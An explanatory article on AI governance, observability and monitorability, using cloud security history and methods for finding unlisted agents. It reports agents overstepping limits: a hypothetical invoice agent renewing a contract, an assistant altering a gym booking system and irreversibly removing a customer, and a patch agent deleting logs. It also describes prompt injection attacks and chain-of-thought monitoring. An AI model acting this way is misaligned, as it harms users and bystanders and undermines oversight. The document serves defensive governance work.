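# Governance, observability and monitorability of AI systems in production

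## AI in production and why existing security controls fit it poorly

An organisation that runs artificial intelligence (AI) in production, meaning in live business use, has to decide what the system may do, keep records good enough to reconstruct what it did, and notice harmful behaviour in time to act. Governance, observability and monitorability cover parts of that work. Security teams already have tools for controlling staff and ordinary software. Between about 2010 and 2023, cloud computing added security primitives, which are basic controls, such as identity or an activity log, that a platform supplies and other controls depend on. Most of these tools and controls carry over to AI systems, though their designers did not have AI in mind.

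AI use at work is common but uneven. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the US Census Bureau's latest survey figures, which show AI in use at 25.0% of US establishments and at more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Chatbots are the most widespread form. In a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 47% of respondents said their organisations were scaling them across the enterprise, according to ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains*. AI agents, which act as well as answer, are gaining ground mainly in large companies. The survey report, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 40% of respondents at organisations with annual revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Respondents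 were describing their own employers, and "scaling" is a loose term, so the direction of change is more reliable than its size.

### Three forms of use

Most of these systems use a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce new text in response to its input. A provider supplies the model or the platform it runs on, and a deployer puts the model to use. What the model can affect depends almost entirely on the software around it, which differs across three forms of use.

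When an employee uses a chat assistant, nothing happens in the company's systems until that person reads the answer and decides to act on it. In an application built on a model's API, the company's own software sends the model a request and uses the reply at a point that programmers fixed beforehand, for instance to summarise a complaint or sort incoming mail. The program follows the same steps even though the model's wording varies.

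An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out steps, using tools, to complete a task. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the cycle an agent follows. The agent takes in instructions, uses them to fetch further context from other resources, processes the results, may take some action, and returns a response. It can go back to the model many times during this cycle, each time with new data or new tools. A single change of settings can turn a chat assistant into an agent, as when an administrator connects it to a mailbox and lets it send email.

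A tool is a function that an agent can call, such as sending an email or querying a database. The harness is the software that connects the model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment. It coordinates the work but does not by itself isolate the agent from the machine it runs on, according to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026). Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common protocol for discovering and using outside tools and data sources. One MCP connection may expose actions with very different consequences, such as searching a ticket system and administering it, and a company that approves the connection may not have considered both.

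Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads, and the model follows them instead of its user's. This is possible because a language model receives both its user's instructions and the documents it consults as text, and cannot reliably tell genuine instructions from planted ones. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, gives the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Jason Clinton, deputy security chief at the model provider Anthropic, reports in *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026) that such attacks succeed less often as models improve, though the rate is not zero. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) summarises comments that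 companies and research groups sent to NIST, some of which cite attacks that adapt to a defence and get past it more than 90% of the time. These findings can both be true, because the average success rate of ordinary attempts is a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker will succeed.

### The invoice agent

OpenAI gives an example that involves no attacker. A company uses an agent to process invoices. The agent finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The payment system may well accept both the vendor and the amount, but renewal means signing a contract with legal consequences, which nobody asked the agent to do. An employee would recognise this as a new commitment and refer it to a manager. A conventional program would stop because its rules do not cover the case. The agent may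 infer that renewal serves its task and make the payment.

The example is invented, but something similar happened in Australia in August 2026. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that a user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes, and the assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also took another customer off a waiting list and could not reverse the removal.

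Vendors often conflate four terms that can be distinguished using the example of the invoice agent. *Governance* means the rules, roles and decisions that determine which AI uses an organisation allows, under what limits, and who is responsible for them. For the invoice agent, it would include a decision that the agent may pay approved invoices, a rule that a manager must approve any new contract, and the name of the person responsible for the agent's mistakes.

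*Observability* is how far the organisation can use the records its systems emit to reconstruct what an AI system did and why. Suppose the renewal went through and the finance director asks how the company came to owe another year's fees. The organisation could answer from records of who started the task, what the agent had read, which tool it called and what followed, but not from a bank statement.

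*Monitoring* means examining an AI system's outputs, actions or reasoning to detect harmful behaviour. The monitor might be a person, a fixed rule or a second model that checks each proposed payment and flags any that fall outside the task. *Monitorability* is how reliably a monitor could detect a given kind of behaviour from what it can observe of the model. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. If the invoice agent writes that renewing the subscription will keep invoices moving, the monitor has evidence that the payment is outside the task. Without that reasoning, the monitor sees only an ordinary transfer to a familiar vendor, though the company's logs could be complete in both cases. Better record-keeping therefore improves observability without necessarily improving monitorability, which also depends on the model.

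### Three properties that defeat older controls

In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) argue that existing controls fit agents poorly because of three properties of agents, which would explain why a company's controls let the renewal through. They build a commercial control product for agents and report no measured outcomes, so their argument rests on reasoning about design.

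An agent may exist for a single task, while a company hires an employee for years and sets up a service to run for months. In security, a *principal* is any person, program or agent that can request an action and be granted or refused it. If a control requires someone to register each principal by hand before it acts, staff will either skip the step or, because it is a bottleneck, run the agent where the control does not apply.

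Agents also choose their actions at run time. An engineer can list everything a conventional service might call by reading its code, but an agent's model picks the tool and composes the request at the moment of use, so nobody can write out the full list in advance. Clinton describes an agent at Anthropic that helped with security incidents and could read production logs, post in the Slack messaging system and draft documents. In November 2025 the team replaced its model with a newer one and changed nothing else. During an incident the agent found the root cause, noted that no human had arrived yet, and asked another agent over Slack to write a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it reached production, which Clinton reasonably takes as a sign that the controls held. The case also shows how little a list of permissions can reveal, since permission to post messages had looked harmless but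 gave the agent a way to get code changed.

Lastly, anyone who can call a model's interface can create an agent, so no central list of agents exists unless someone finds them and compiles one. Security teams call the unapproved ones shadow AI, a term for any AI used inside an organisation without the knowledge or approval of those responsible for security. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of US firms used AI in a business function, while workers used it for their tasks in 23% of firms. The gap shows that employees sometimes start using AI before their employer formally adopts it, but it does not measure shadow AI, because the firms themselves reported the use.

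### What each older control misses

Staff accounts are designed for people, who join, change jobs and leave. Agents do not, and a common workaround is to let an agent use an employee's credentials. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that nobody can then tell from the logs whether the agent or the employee took an action. If the invoice agent ran under an accounts clerk's login, the records would show the clerk renewing the subscription. Clinton sees little difficulty when an employee is at the keyboard and answers for the result, or when an agent has its own account with narrow access. Accountability becomes unclear between these cases, when an agent uses a person's authority in systems that the person is not watching.

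Service accounts, the identities that companies give to programs, fit agents better. They establish which program is calling, which is almost enough to predict what a fixed program will do, but not what an agent will do. The Australian Signals Directorate illustrates the danger with an agent that installs security patches and has broad rights to change files. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow this, even though the requester's would not. The usual remedy is least privilege, the principle that each user or program should have only the access its work requires. Booth and colleagues ask industry how to apply that principle when nobody can fully predict at deployment which actions an agent will need to take.

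Network rules and API gateways control which programs may reach which services. For an agent, the important details are usually inside the request, such as the recipient of an email or the amount of a transfer. A rule that lets the invoice agent reach the payment service does not limit which payments it may make. Oswal and Cadeddu would have a control check those details, which is an improvement but can still miss a bad payment. In the invoice example, the vendor and amount were both acceptable and only the purpose was wrong, but a payment request need not include its purpose.

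Developers can also write checks into the agent's own program, which Oswal and Cadeddu say is the most common approach. Because the check is part of the agent, a fault or intrusion that affects the agent can also disable the check, and the team that wants the agent to work can loosen the check when it updates the agent. Oswal and Cadeddu concede that such checks are simpler, faster and sufficient where the agent has a small, fixed set of actions, stays among systems that trust each other, and nobody will ever have to prove its conduct to an outsider. Many modest internal agents probably meet these conditions.

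Ordinary logs remain useful for finding faults, but they are weaker evidence in a dispute because the party whose conduct is in question wrote and stores them. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that long chains of reasoning and large amounts of context make agent logs bulky and repetitive, and that when several agents share a task, the record of a decision may be scattered among them. An accurate log can also mislead. If an attacker takes over a minor tool and uses it to steer a trusted procurement agent, the log shows a legitimate agent approving payments, and investigators may look elsewhere for some time.

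### The case for extending what exists

Many security specialists would accept most of these complaints but still reject the idea that agents need their own discipline. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies argue that AI systems face many of the same threats as other IT because they run on software and hardware and communicate over networks, so organisations should manage them within existing security frameworks. Least privilege still applies, as does zero trust, the principle that a system should verify every request, even one from inside the company's network. A separate regime for AI could also leave gaps where it meets the old one, since data passes constantly between AI and other systems.

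Industry largely agrees. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) drew more than 80 substantive comments, and Wallsten and Oh Lam found that the most common position, shared by Amazon and Microsoft among others, was to extend existing frameworks rather than build a new one. Many of the commenters sell security products or cloud services, so this is better evidence of what industry wants than of what works. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, by NIST staff (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), similarly reports wide agreement that agents bring novel threats and that the fundamentals of cyber security remain relevant but will need adapting.

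The two camps are closer than they sound. Oswal and Cadeddu build on existing identity standards and want to add a layer above them. The Australian Signals Directorate describes its approach as an extension of existing controls, but concedes that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always carry over to agents. Its proposals would take a good deal of new engineering, since it wants each agent to have its own cryptographic identity and a central service to check the agent's authority at every request. Until standards mature, it would confine agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

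OpenAI's remedy for the invoice agent adapts the familiar principle of least privilege by granting authority by task instead of by role. The agent's authority covers paying routine invoices, and any new commitment goes to an independent approver. To enforce this, the company needs a statement of the task that software can read, and a control outside the agent that checks each proposed payment against that statement before it goes through.

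## How cloud computing got its basic security controls

Cloud computing, in which companies rent servers and storage from a provider over the internet, already has the kind of outside controls the invoice agent needs. Customers create a server or open a stored file by sending a request to the provider's application programming interface (API), where the provider can check and record what they do. The timeline is easiest to establish for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, because it announced each control publicly. Some controls were available for years before AWS turned them on for everyone.

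### Identity and permission

An early AWS account had one set of master keys, which every person and program using the account had to share. Alestic's *Improving Security on EC2 With AWS Identity and Access Management (IAM)*, a post by an AWS user, gives the example of a server that backs up its own disk on a schedule. The backup job needed the master keys, so the server kept them in a file. Anyone who broke into the server could control the whole account and run up charges on it.

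AWS released a preview of its answer, Identity and Access Management (IAM), on 2 September 2010. IAM let each person or program have its own credentials, which an administrator could disable separately. AWS (2010) said this removed the need to share passwords or keys. AWS's *Happy 10th Birthday* dates the general release to May 2011. New users start with no permissions, according to the launch post, AWS's *IAM*. They gain permissions through policies, written rules that allow or deny particular actions on particular resources.

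When a request arrives, AWS normally authenticates the sender, gathers the details of the request and compares them with every policy that applies. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues give the exact rules for this comparison in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*. A request has four parts: the principal, the action, the resource and the context, such as the name of the file. Each policy statement specifies the same four things and an effect, either allow or deny. AWS allows a request only if at least one matching statement allows it and none denies it, so a request that matches no statement is denied. A company can also set limits for all its accounts at once, and a request has to satisfy those too.

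Under these rules the backup job can have credentials that only let it create backups, so a thief would gain very little by stealing them. In June 2012 AWS added roles for servers. A role gives a server a set of permissions through temporary credentials that AWS replaces frequently, so nobody has to store a permanent key on the machine. Software on the server collects the credentials from a local address that only that server can reach. This arrangement still had a weakness, which an intruder exploited at Capital One in 2019.

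### The activity log

IAM could refuse requests, but it did not give customers a history of the ones it allowed. AWS launched CloudTrail on 13 November 2013 to record API calls and deliver the log files to the customer's own storage. InfoQ (2014) reported that each entry gives the time of the call, the action, the resources affected and the address the call came from. Each entry also gives the identity that made the call, so an administrator investigating a deleted server can find out which user deleted it.

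Customers could turn on CloudTrail in two clicks (AWS, 2013), but those who had not done so before an incident had no history to consult afterwards. AWS addressed this on 14 August 2017 by giving every customer a record of the past seven days without any setup (AWS, 2017). By June 2018, the default record covered 90 days and included read-only requests, such as listing resources.

CloudTrail separates *management events*, such as creating a server or changing a permission, from *data events*, a large category that includes opening a stored file. AWS's *New* states that CloudTrail does not record data events by default and that customers may pay extra to record them. A company that relies on the default record can therefore learn who changed the settings on its customer files, but not who read them.

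### Public storage

AWS's storage service, S3, keeps files in containers called buckets. New buckets have always been private, but customers could open them to the whole internet, and many did so by mistake. By 2018 there were public search tools for finding exposed buckets, and Rapid7 (2018) recommended two of them to companies that wanted to check their own.

AWS first tried warning customers. In 2017 it labelled public S3 buckets, moved them to the top of the list in its web console and made its permission checker free. TechTarget's *How to block public access for AWS S3 bucket security* concludes that "none of this seemed to work". On 15 November 2018 AWS introduced Block Public Access, a control that intervenes instead of only warning.

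AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access* describes the control's four settings. Two reject any new permission that would make a bucket or file public, one for each of the two ways S3 grants access. The other two cancel the effect of public permissions that already exist. To decide what counts as public, AWS uses automated reasoning, software that works out logically whether a permission would let outsiders in. An administrator can apply the settings to an entire account, and nobody can then override them for a single bucket.

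From the start, buckets that people created in the web console had all four settings on, but buckets that programs created did not have them on by default until April 2023. The risk of breaking systems that depended on the old default helps explain the delay. AWS's *Heads-Up* tells customers to review their code and scripts for anything that relies on public buckets. The change covered only new buckets, and a customer with the right permission can still remove the block, but exposing files in a new bucket now takes a deliberate step.

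### Controls from outside the platforms

AWS could control what happened on its own platform, but it could not stop an employee from putting company files in another cloud service without asking. In 2012 the research firm Gartner coined the term "cloud access security broker" for products that address this problem. A broker sits between a company's users and the cloud services they use. When a request passes through, the broker can identify the user, apply the company's rules, encrypt or block the data, and log the event. Some brokers need software on every device, which works only on devices the company manages, and no broker can stop traffic that does not pass through it.

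Posture management continuously scans cloud accounts for unsafe settings, excess permissions and unlisted assets. A typical rule, in Spectral's *Ensure that S3 Buckets are configured with 'Block public access (bucket settings)'*, passes a bucket only if each of the four public-access settings is on for either the bucket or its account. Such scans find mistakes in places that no administrator would check by hand. They do not block requests, so an exposed bucket stays open until the next scan finds it and someone fixes it. Excess permissions are harder to detect than public buckets because detecting them requires knowing what access a user or program needs. AWS began to help with this in April 2021 by generating narrower policies from records of past access.

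Under the *shared responsibility* model, the provider secures the infrastructure and the customer secures its own applications, identities and settings. Customers cannot inspect a provider's data centre themselves, so providers hire independent auditors to examine their controls and certify them against a published standard. This certification does not cover what the customer is responsible for securing.

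### Capital One, 2019

In March 2019 an intruder copied credit card applications that the bank Capital One kept in AWS. The intruder succeeded even though AWS already had every control described so far, except the 2021 policy generator and the 2023 default. *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (Martini, 2019), the FBI's sworn account, describes how the intruder did it.

Capital One had misconfigured a firewall, which let commands from the internet reach a server and run there. The intruder used one command to obtain temporary credentials for a role belonging to the firewall, a second to list the bank's more than 700 storage buckets using that role, and a third to copy the contents of the buckets that role could read. The data covered about 100 million people who had applied for cards, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Superseding Indictment* (2021), which alleges that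 the same person took data from more than 30 organisations.

IAM did not prevent the theft because the credentials were genuine and the role had permission to read the files. According to the indictment, the intruder implicitly passed off the commands as those of permitted users. Block Public Access did not help either, because the intruder did not need the buckets to be public. Requests from an outsider's computer would not have passed through a broker between the bank's staff and their cloud services.

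Capital One's logs recorded the role listing buckets on 22 March, which the role did not normally do, from addresses belonging to the anonymity network Tor. Yet the bank learned of the theft only on 17 July, 117 days later, when a stranger emailed to report that some of its data appeared to be on the code-sharing site GitHub. A company with only CloudTrail's default 90-day history would by then have lost the March entries. Capital One had evidently kept its logs for longer, which let it reconstruct the theft, but nobody had used them to stop it.

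The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, blamed management as well as technology. Its *Consent Order* (2020) found that Capital One had not set up effective risk assessment before it moved to the cloud, and that its network controls, data loss protection and alert handling were inadequate. Internal audit had missed numerous weaknesses, and the board had not held managers to account for some of the weaknesses that audit did raise. Capital One paid $80 million and neither admitted nor denied the findings. The findings concern the bank's whole cloud operation, so they do not establish that an alert went off during this theft.

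AWS and its critics disagreed about how much AWS was to blame. In a letter quoted in CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*, Stephen Schmidt, then AWS's chief security officer, attributed the breach to the customer's firewall and to permissions that were "likely broader than intended". Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden replied that AWS shared responsibility. The intruder had used server-side request forgery, which tricks a server into sending a request the attacker chooses, in this case to the local address that provides credentials. The senators said that Google had built in mandatory protection against this in 2013 and Microsoft in 2017. AWS answered that an intruder with that level of access could have used other methods.

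Both accounts are plausible, because the theft needed both the customer's errors and the provider's design. AWS changed that design in November 2019, when it released a second version of the credential service, described in AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities*. In the new version, software must first request a secret token, using a type of web request that misconfigured firewalls rarely let through, and then present the token to get credentials. AWS also limits how far the reply carrying the token can travel, so that by default it cannot leave the server. But the old version stayed on by default, and AWS did not announce until November 2023 that new types of server would support only the new version unless a customer chose otherwise (InfoQ, 2023).

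### Whether AI is repeating this history

Many people in the security industry say that companies are repeating the mistakes they made with the cloud, but faster, as they adopt AI. Security Point Break's *AI is Recreating Cloud’s Identity Mess in Months, Not Years* (2026) collects versions of this claim from RSAC, a large security conference. Sriram Santhanam of the company Human Managed said there that the cloud took about ten years to reach 40% of enterprises and generative AI took about two. Other speakers said that companies were giving agents broad, permanent credentials and losing track of them, much as they once did with cloud accounts.

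Most of these speakers work for companies that sell remedies, including Okta, CrowdStrike, Oasis Security and Mitiga. So does Shashwat Sehgal, chief executive of the access-control company P0 Security, who makes the most specific version of the argument. In *AI Agents are Recreating the Access Problems that Broke Early Cloud Security*, Sehgal argues that developers are repeating a mistake by granting an agent broad permissions because they cannot predict what it will need, and then treating any request with a valid credential as legitimate. Akhila Nama, who runs enterprise security at the file-storage company Box, made a related point at RSAC from an operator's perspective, saying that an identity that stays valid until someone revokes it is a poor fit for a coding agent that can install 10 or 15 extensions in a day.

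The figures for the speed of adoption deserve little weight because they conflict and don't measure security failures. Okta's Sandeep Kumbhat said 51% of organisations were deploying agents, while an Okta slide in the same article put the share at 91%. Sehgal's comparison is stronger because it closely fits the Capital One case, in which a program had more access than its work required and a valid credential was enough to use that access. But agents differ from the cloud in how easily an unsafe default can be fixed. AWS could fix one for all new customers at once because it received every request to its services, whereas one agent may use tools from a dozen companies, none of which sees everything it does.

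### Five tests for a mature control

The cloud's history suggests five tests of whether a security primitive is mature enough for other controls to depend on it. These tests are specific to this reference and are not an industry standard.

1. Every request passes through it. An attacker will look for a route that avoids the control.
2. It operates outside the thing it governs, unlike the checks that developers write into an agent's own program.
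3. It gives the same decision for the same input. Without this, nobody can test a rule today and rely on it tomorrow.
4. It is on by default. CloudTrail and Block Public Access each existed for about four years before they met this test, and customers who had not turned them on went without.
5. The customer can check its record. A company that has to explain an incident needs evidence of its own.

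IAM comes close to passing all five. Every API call goes through it, more than 1.2 billion a second according to AWS's *An unexpected discovery*, and the check happens in AWS's services, where the customer's programs can't reach it. It also refuses requests by default, except from the holder of the account's master credentials, who has full access without any policy granting it (AWS, 2025). AWS advises customers to stop using those credentials for everyday calls, but any who ignore the advice still face the old danger. IAM also doesn't cover software that logs in directly to a database on a rented server, because that login sends no request to AWS.

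On the third test, the evidence for IAM is unusually good. Chakarov and colleagues spent four years building a new version of the decision software and a mathematical proof that the code matches its specification. They also proved 52 properties of the specification, including the rule that a denial overrides any permission. Such a proof can't catch everything the specification gets wrong, so during 2023 they also ran the new software alongside the old on live requests. This exposed rare cases that the specification had missed. After eight rounds, the two versions gave the same decisions on 10<sup>15</sup> requests, and AWS switched over in 2024. The work shows that IAM applies a policy correctly, but not that the customer wrote the right policy. At Capital One, IAM correctly applied an overly broad permission, which let the intruder in.

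IAM depends on CloudTrail for the fifth test, because CloudTrail records the calls that customers' users and programs make. Customers can also read their own policies, but they have to trust AWS and its auditors about the software that makes the access decisions.

CloudTrail's results are more mixed. AWS writes the log outside the customer's systems, and AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* describes the default record as searchable, downloadable and impossible to alter. That satisfies the second and fifth tests. The third applies only loosely, because CloudTrail's only decision about a request is whether to log it, which depends on the type of event and the customer's settings. CloudTrail passes the first and fourth tests for management events but fails them for data events, which customers must choose to record. Copying files, as the intruder did at Capital One, is a data event.

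## Finding and listing the AI systems in use

An organisation's AI systems may run in a browser tab, on a laptop, in a cloud account or inside software bought for another purpose. No single provider sees them all, so the organisation can list them only by combining records, most of which it keeps for other reasons.

### How much AI goes unlisted

Shadow AI is hard to measure, partly because its users often don't disclose it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 global study of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies and 61% had avoided revealing their use of AI. The first figure includes misuse of approved tools, so it overstates shadow AI in the strict sense.

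Security vendors also publish figures, but they benefit if the problem looks large. One vendor cited by Canale and Soulis examined nearly 10,000 developer environments and found at least one MCP server in 50.8% of them. The same vendor reports that security teams know of roughly a third of their organisation's AI, but it studied only its own customers, who had already bought a product for finding unknown AI. Wiz's *AI Security Posture Management (AI-SPM)* reports that 25% of organisations lack visibility into which AI services they run. Wiz sells cloud security software and gives no sample size.

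The newest widely quoted figures come from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach report, for which the Ponemon Institute studied 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM sponsored the research and analysed the results (IBM, 2026). ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that incidents involving shadow AI rose to 43% of the sample from 20% a year earlier, while Cybersecurity Dive (2026) describes the 43% as a share of security incidents, a different measure. Breaches involving shadow AI cost $5.39 million on average, against $4.99 million for all breaches. Only 29% of the organisations regularly audited for unapproved AI, down from 34%.

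These figures show only a correlation. The report measures each cost factor in isolation, so a large company with data in many places could have both more shadow AI and costlier breaches without one causing the other. Every organisation in the study had suffered a breach, so it can't show whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely. Ponemon also chose its sample by judgement and draws a different one each year, so the rise from 20% to 43% may partly reflect who took part. Companies may also have become better at recognising shadow AI. ComplexDiscovery points out that the findings favour identity and security products, which IBM sells.

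Canale and Soulis give a separate reason to care about unlisted agents, which is that agents can create more of them. An agent may leave behind scripts, automations and MCP servers that nobody approved, and some of those call models and create things in turn. Their model of the number of unapproved items, *X*, from one month to the next is

*X*<sub>t+1</sub> = (1 − δ + σφ)*X*<sub>t</sub> + ρ*A*<sub>t</sub>

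Here δ is the share of items that disappear each month, because the company retires them or staff abandon them. φ is the share that can create new items by themselves, and σ is how many each of those creates. *A* is the number of employees using unapproved agents, each of whom adds ρ items. If σφ exceeds δ, the total grows exponentially. With illustrative values of 0.10 for σφ and 0.5 for ρ, the total grows without limit if 5% of items disappear each month, but settles at 10 per employee using unapproved agents if 15% do. Nobody has measured σ, so the model doesn't show that any company's total is growing exponentially. Discovery matters in the model because a company can't deliberately raise δ by retiring items it hasn't found.

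### Where to look

**Network and browser records.** Web proxies and cloud access brokers compare traffic with a catalogue of known services. Microsoft's catalogue has more than 31,000 applications, according to Canale and Soulis, and its tool can't discover unlisted ones. This method suits chatbots that staff open in a browser, but it is weaker for agents, because the log may show that a laptop contacted a model provider without showing whether an approved application or an unapproved script did so. A laptop outside the office network may bypass the proxy, and a model running on the laptop itself produces no outside traffic. Browser records can also help with AI features that a vendor adds to already approved software. According to Kovrr's *AI Security Posture Management* (2026), these features create nothing in the customer's cloud account for a scan to find.

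**Sign-in records and connector grants.** Single sign-on logs show which outside services employees use with their work accounts. Connector grants are permissions an employee gives an outside application to read, say, a mailbox or shared drive. They are especially useful because they show what data the application can reach. Neither record covers personal accounts or programs that use an API key instead of signing in.

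**Cloud account inventories.** A cloud provider's API can list the managed model services in an account and the servers on which a company might run its own models. The company can only check accounts it knows about, so it would miss a separate account that an engineer pays for with a personal card.

**Code scans.** A scanner can find an agent before it runs by searching a company's code for agent frameworks, calls to model providers and MCP settings. A scan doesn't show whether anyone deployed the code. It also misses agents that employees assemble in a vendor's web console and scripts stored only on a laptop.

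**Bills.** A model provider's invoice shows paid use wherever the program runs, though several agents that share a key may appear as one customer. ComplexDiscovery also suggests checking expense reports for AI subscriptions. Bills don't show the use of free tools, which is common. In the 2025 global study, 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools, and 42% used tools from their employer.

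**Existing telemetry.** Developers often record their applications' calls to models to find faults and control costs. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) proposes a program that reads these records and registers any AI system missing from the company's list. This could catch an experiment that became a product without a security review. It would miss any system whose developers never turned on recording, which is likely in a hurried experiment.

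Finding agents on laptops requires a further method, because an agent there can act with all of its user's permissions. Microsoft (2026) announced a tool for finding agents on Windows devices, beginning with OpenClaw and expanding to other products such as Claude Code. A list of products works for commercial agents but not for a script that an employee wrote. Canale and Soulis compared the traces left on one machine by Claude Code and a home-made agent. Claude Code left traces in all six places they checked, including installation records and settings files. The home-made agent left only a network connection and a command shell, the program that runs typed commands.

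Ordinary developer tools open connections and run commands, as AI agents do. Canale and Soulis call a program an agent's *behavioural twin* if it behaves identically but talks to a service that isn't AI. A rule based only on behaviour must flag both the agent and its twin, or neither. Their detector also checks which service the program talks to. On one workstation, they ran 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 harmless workloads, five times each. Two behaviour-only rules flagged every twin, while the detector flagged no twins and found each agent in most runs.

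The detector did worse with an agent that ran intermittently, catching it in only about one scan in three. For some providers, it relies on Windows' temporary record of recent address lookups, which lasts one to five minutes. The test was small and was run by the people who built the detector, so its successes are weaker evidence than its failures.

### Comparing the sources

Since every source is incomplete, a company has to compare them. Oswal and Cadeddu call this *reconciliation* and argue that its useful output is the disagreement between sources. The table shows how this might work for four invented agents and three sources: a code scan, an inventory of running workloads and a list of issued credentials.

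| Agent | In code? | Running? | Has a credential? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Check that its inventory entry is correct |
| Travel-booking prototype | Yes | No | No | Nothing urgent, since nobody has deployed it |
| Recruitment agent | Yes | No | Yes | Find out whether it runs somewhere unscanned, or revoke the credential |
| Sales-report agent | No | Yes | Yes | Find its owner at once |

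The sales-report agent is the most worrying because it is running and can reach company systems, but nobody can read its code or see who wrote it. Someone may have deployed it from a laptop, or it may belong to a product the company bought. A code scan alone would have missed it, and the workload inventory on its own would have listed it beside the invoice agent with no sign that anything was wrong.

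Matching records is the hard part in practice. An agent's code repository, running program and credential may all have different names, and two agents that share a credential can look like one. A fifth agent that ran on an employee's laptop under a personal account would appear in none of the three sources, so comparing them would not reveal it. There is also little evidence that reconciliation works. Oswal and Cadeddu have written and tested the code-scanning part, but their running product does not use it.

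### Discovery by refusal

Oswal and Cadeddu use another form of discovery in a few private pilots. Their product checks each action an agent requests and refuses any that no rule permits. If nobody has defined the action, the product also records the attempt. Suppose a developer gives the invoice agent a new tool called `renew_contract`. The agent's first attempt to use it fails, and an administrator sees a new record with the action's name and its parameter names, such as `vendor`, `term` and `price`. The administrator can then define the action and decide who must approve it.

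The record leaves out the parameters' values because nobody has yet worked out which fields of an unfamiliar action are sensitive, and one might contain bank details. The database table has no column for values, so even a programming mistake can't store them there.

The table has one row per organisation for each type of action, however many attempts there are. A person who gets an error message usually stops, but an agent may keep retrying, and one stuck in a loop could fill the table if every attempt added a row. Because attempts are combined, investigators can't use the table to reconstruct each one. If the recorder has a fault, the action is still refused, so the worst result is a missing record.

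This method works only for agents that already send their requests through the checkpoint, so it misses most shadow AI. It also depends on how finely the company divides actions. If the invoice agent renewed the subscription with its ordinary payment tool, the action would be familiar and no new row would appear.

### What the inventory should hold

Discovery produces names, which are of little use until someone adds what each system is for and what it can do. OpenAI recommends an entry for every pilot and production agent with its accountable owner, its business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. The model and tools belong there too. An entry for the invoice agent might look like this:

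| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of accounts payable |
| Purpose | Pay approved supplier invoices |
| Model | Provider, model name and exact version |
| Tools | Read the invoice mailbox, look up purchase orders, make payments |
| Data | Invoices, supplier records and bank details |
| Permitted actions | Pay an approved invoice; refer any new contract to a manager |

The exact version matters because a new model can behave differently with the same permissions, as happened with Anthropic's incident-response agent.

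A bill of materials goes further and lists a system's components. Companies already use them for ordinary software, so that when someone finds a flaw in a code library, they can look up which programs contain it. An ordinary bill of materials leaves out some of an agent's components, including its prompts and the tool descriptions its model uses to choose which tool to call. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that a changed tool description can change an agent's behaviour while its code and software packages stay the same. If someone rewrote "pay an approved invoice" as "pay suppliers and keep their services active", the invoice agent might begin renewing contracts, and a conventional software scan would not detect the change.

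*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) presents a bill of materials designed to cover these components. It stores a hash of each prompt, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does, so a reviewer can detect an edit without seeing the prompt. It also covers each tool's source, description, permissions and side effects, along with the agent's memory, the scope of its credentials, the steps that need approval and the logs it keeps.

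Dutta and Moharir filled in the format for 13 open-source agents and compared it with older formats. The new format scored 14 out of 16 on a list of capabilities, against 1 for an ordinary software bill of materials and 1.5 for an existing AI version. They chose the 16 capabilities themselves, so the scores show that the older formats lack fields for agents, not that the new one is complete. They then made 33 changes to the documents, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and their software identified every one. This test assumes that developers update the document whenever they change the agent. The software would miss a tool that was added without updating the document.

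Outside updates can also change a system. OpenAI warns that a connector that can only read data today may be able to write it after an update. It advises companies to keep new actions blocked until the responsible owner has reviewed them. It also recommends keeping a separate list of approved tools that records each tool's owner, its expected effect and the agents that may use it.

### AI posture management

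Vendors sell *AI security posture management* as a way to keep part of this inventory current and check it for unsafe settings. It adapts cloud posture management to models, the data they use and the services around them. According to Wiz, the software first finds managed AI services and self-hosted models, then checks them for known vulnerabilities, secrets left in training data and misconfigured interfaces. Finally, it uses information about permissions and data to rank the faults, so that one in a production model with access to customer records ranks above the same fault in a test system.

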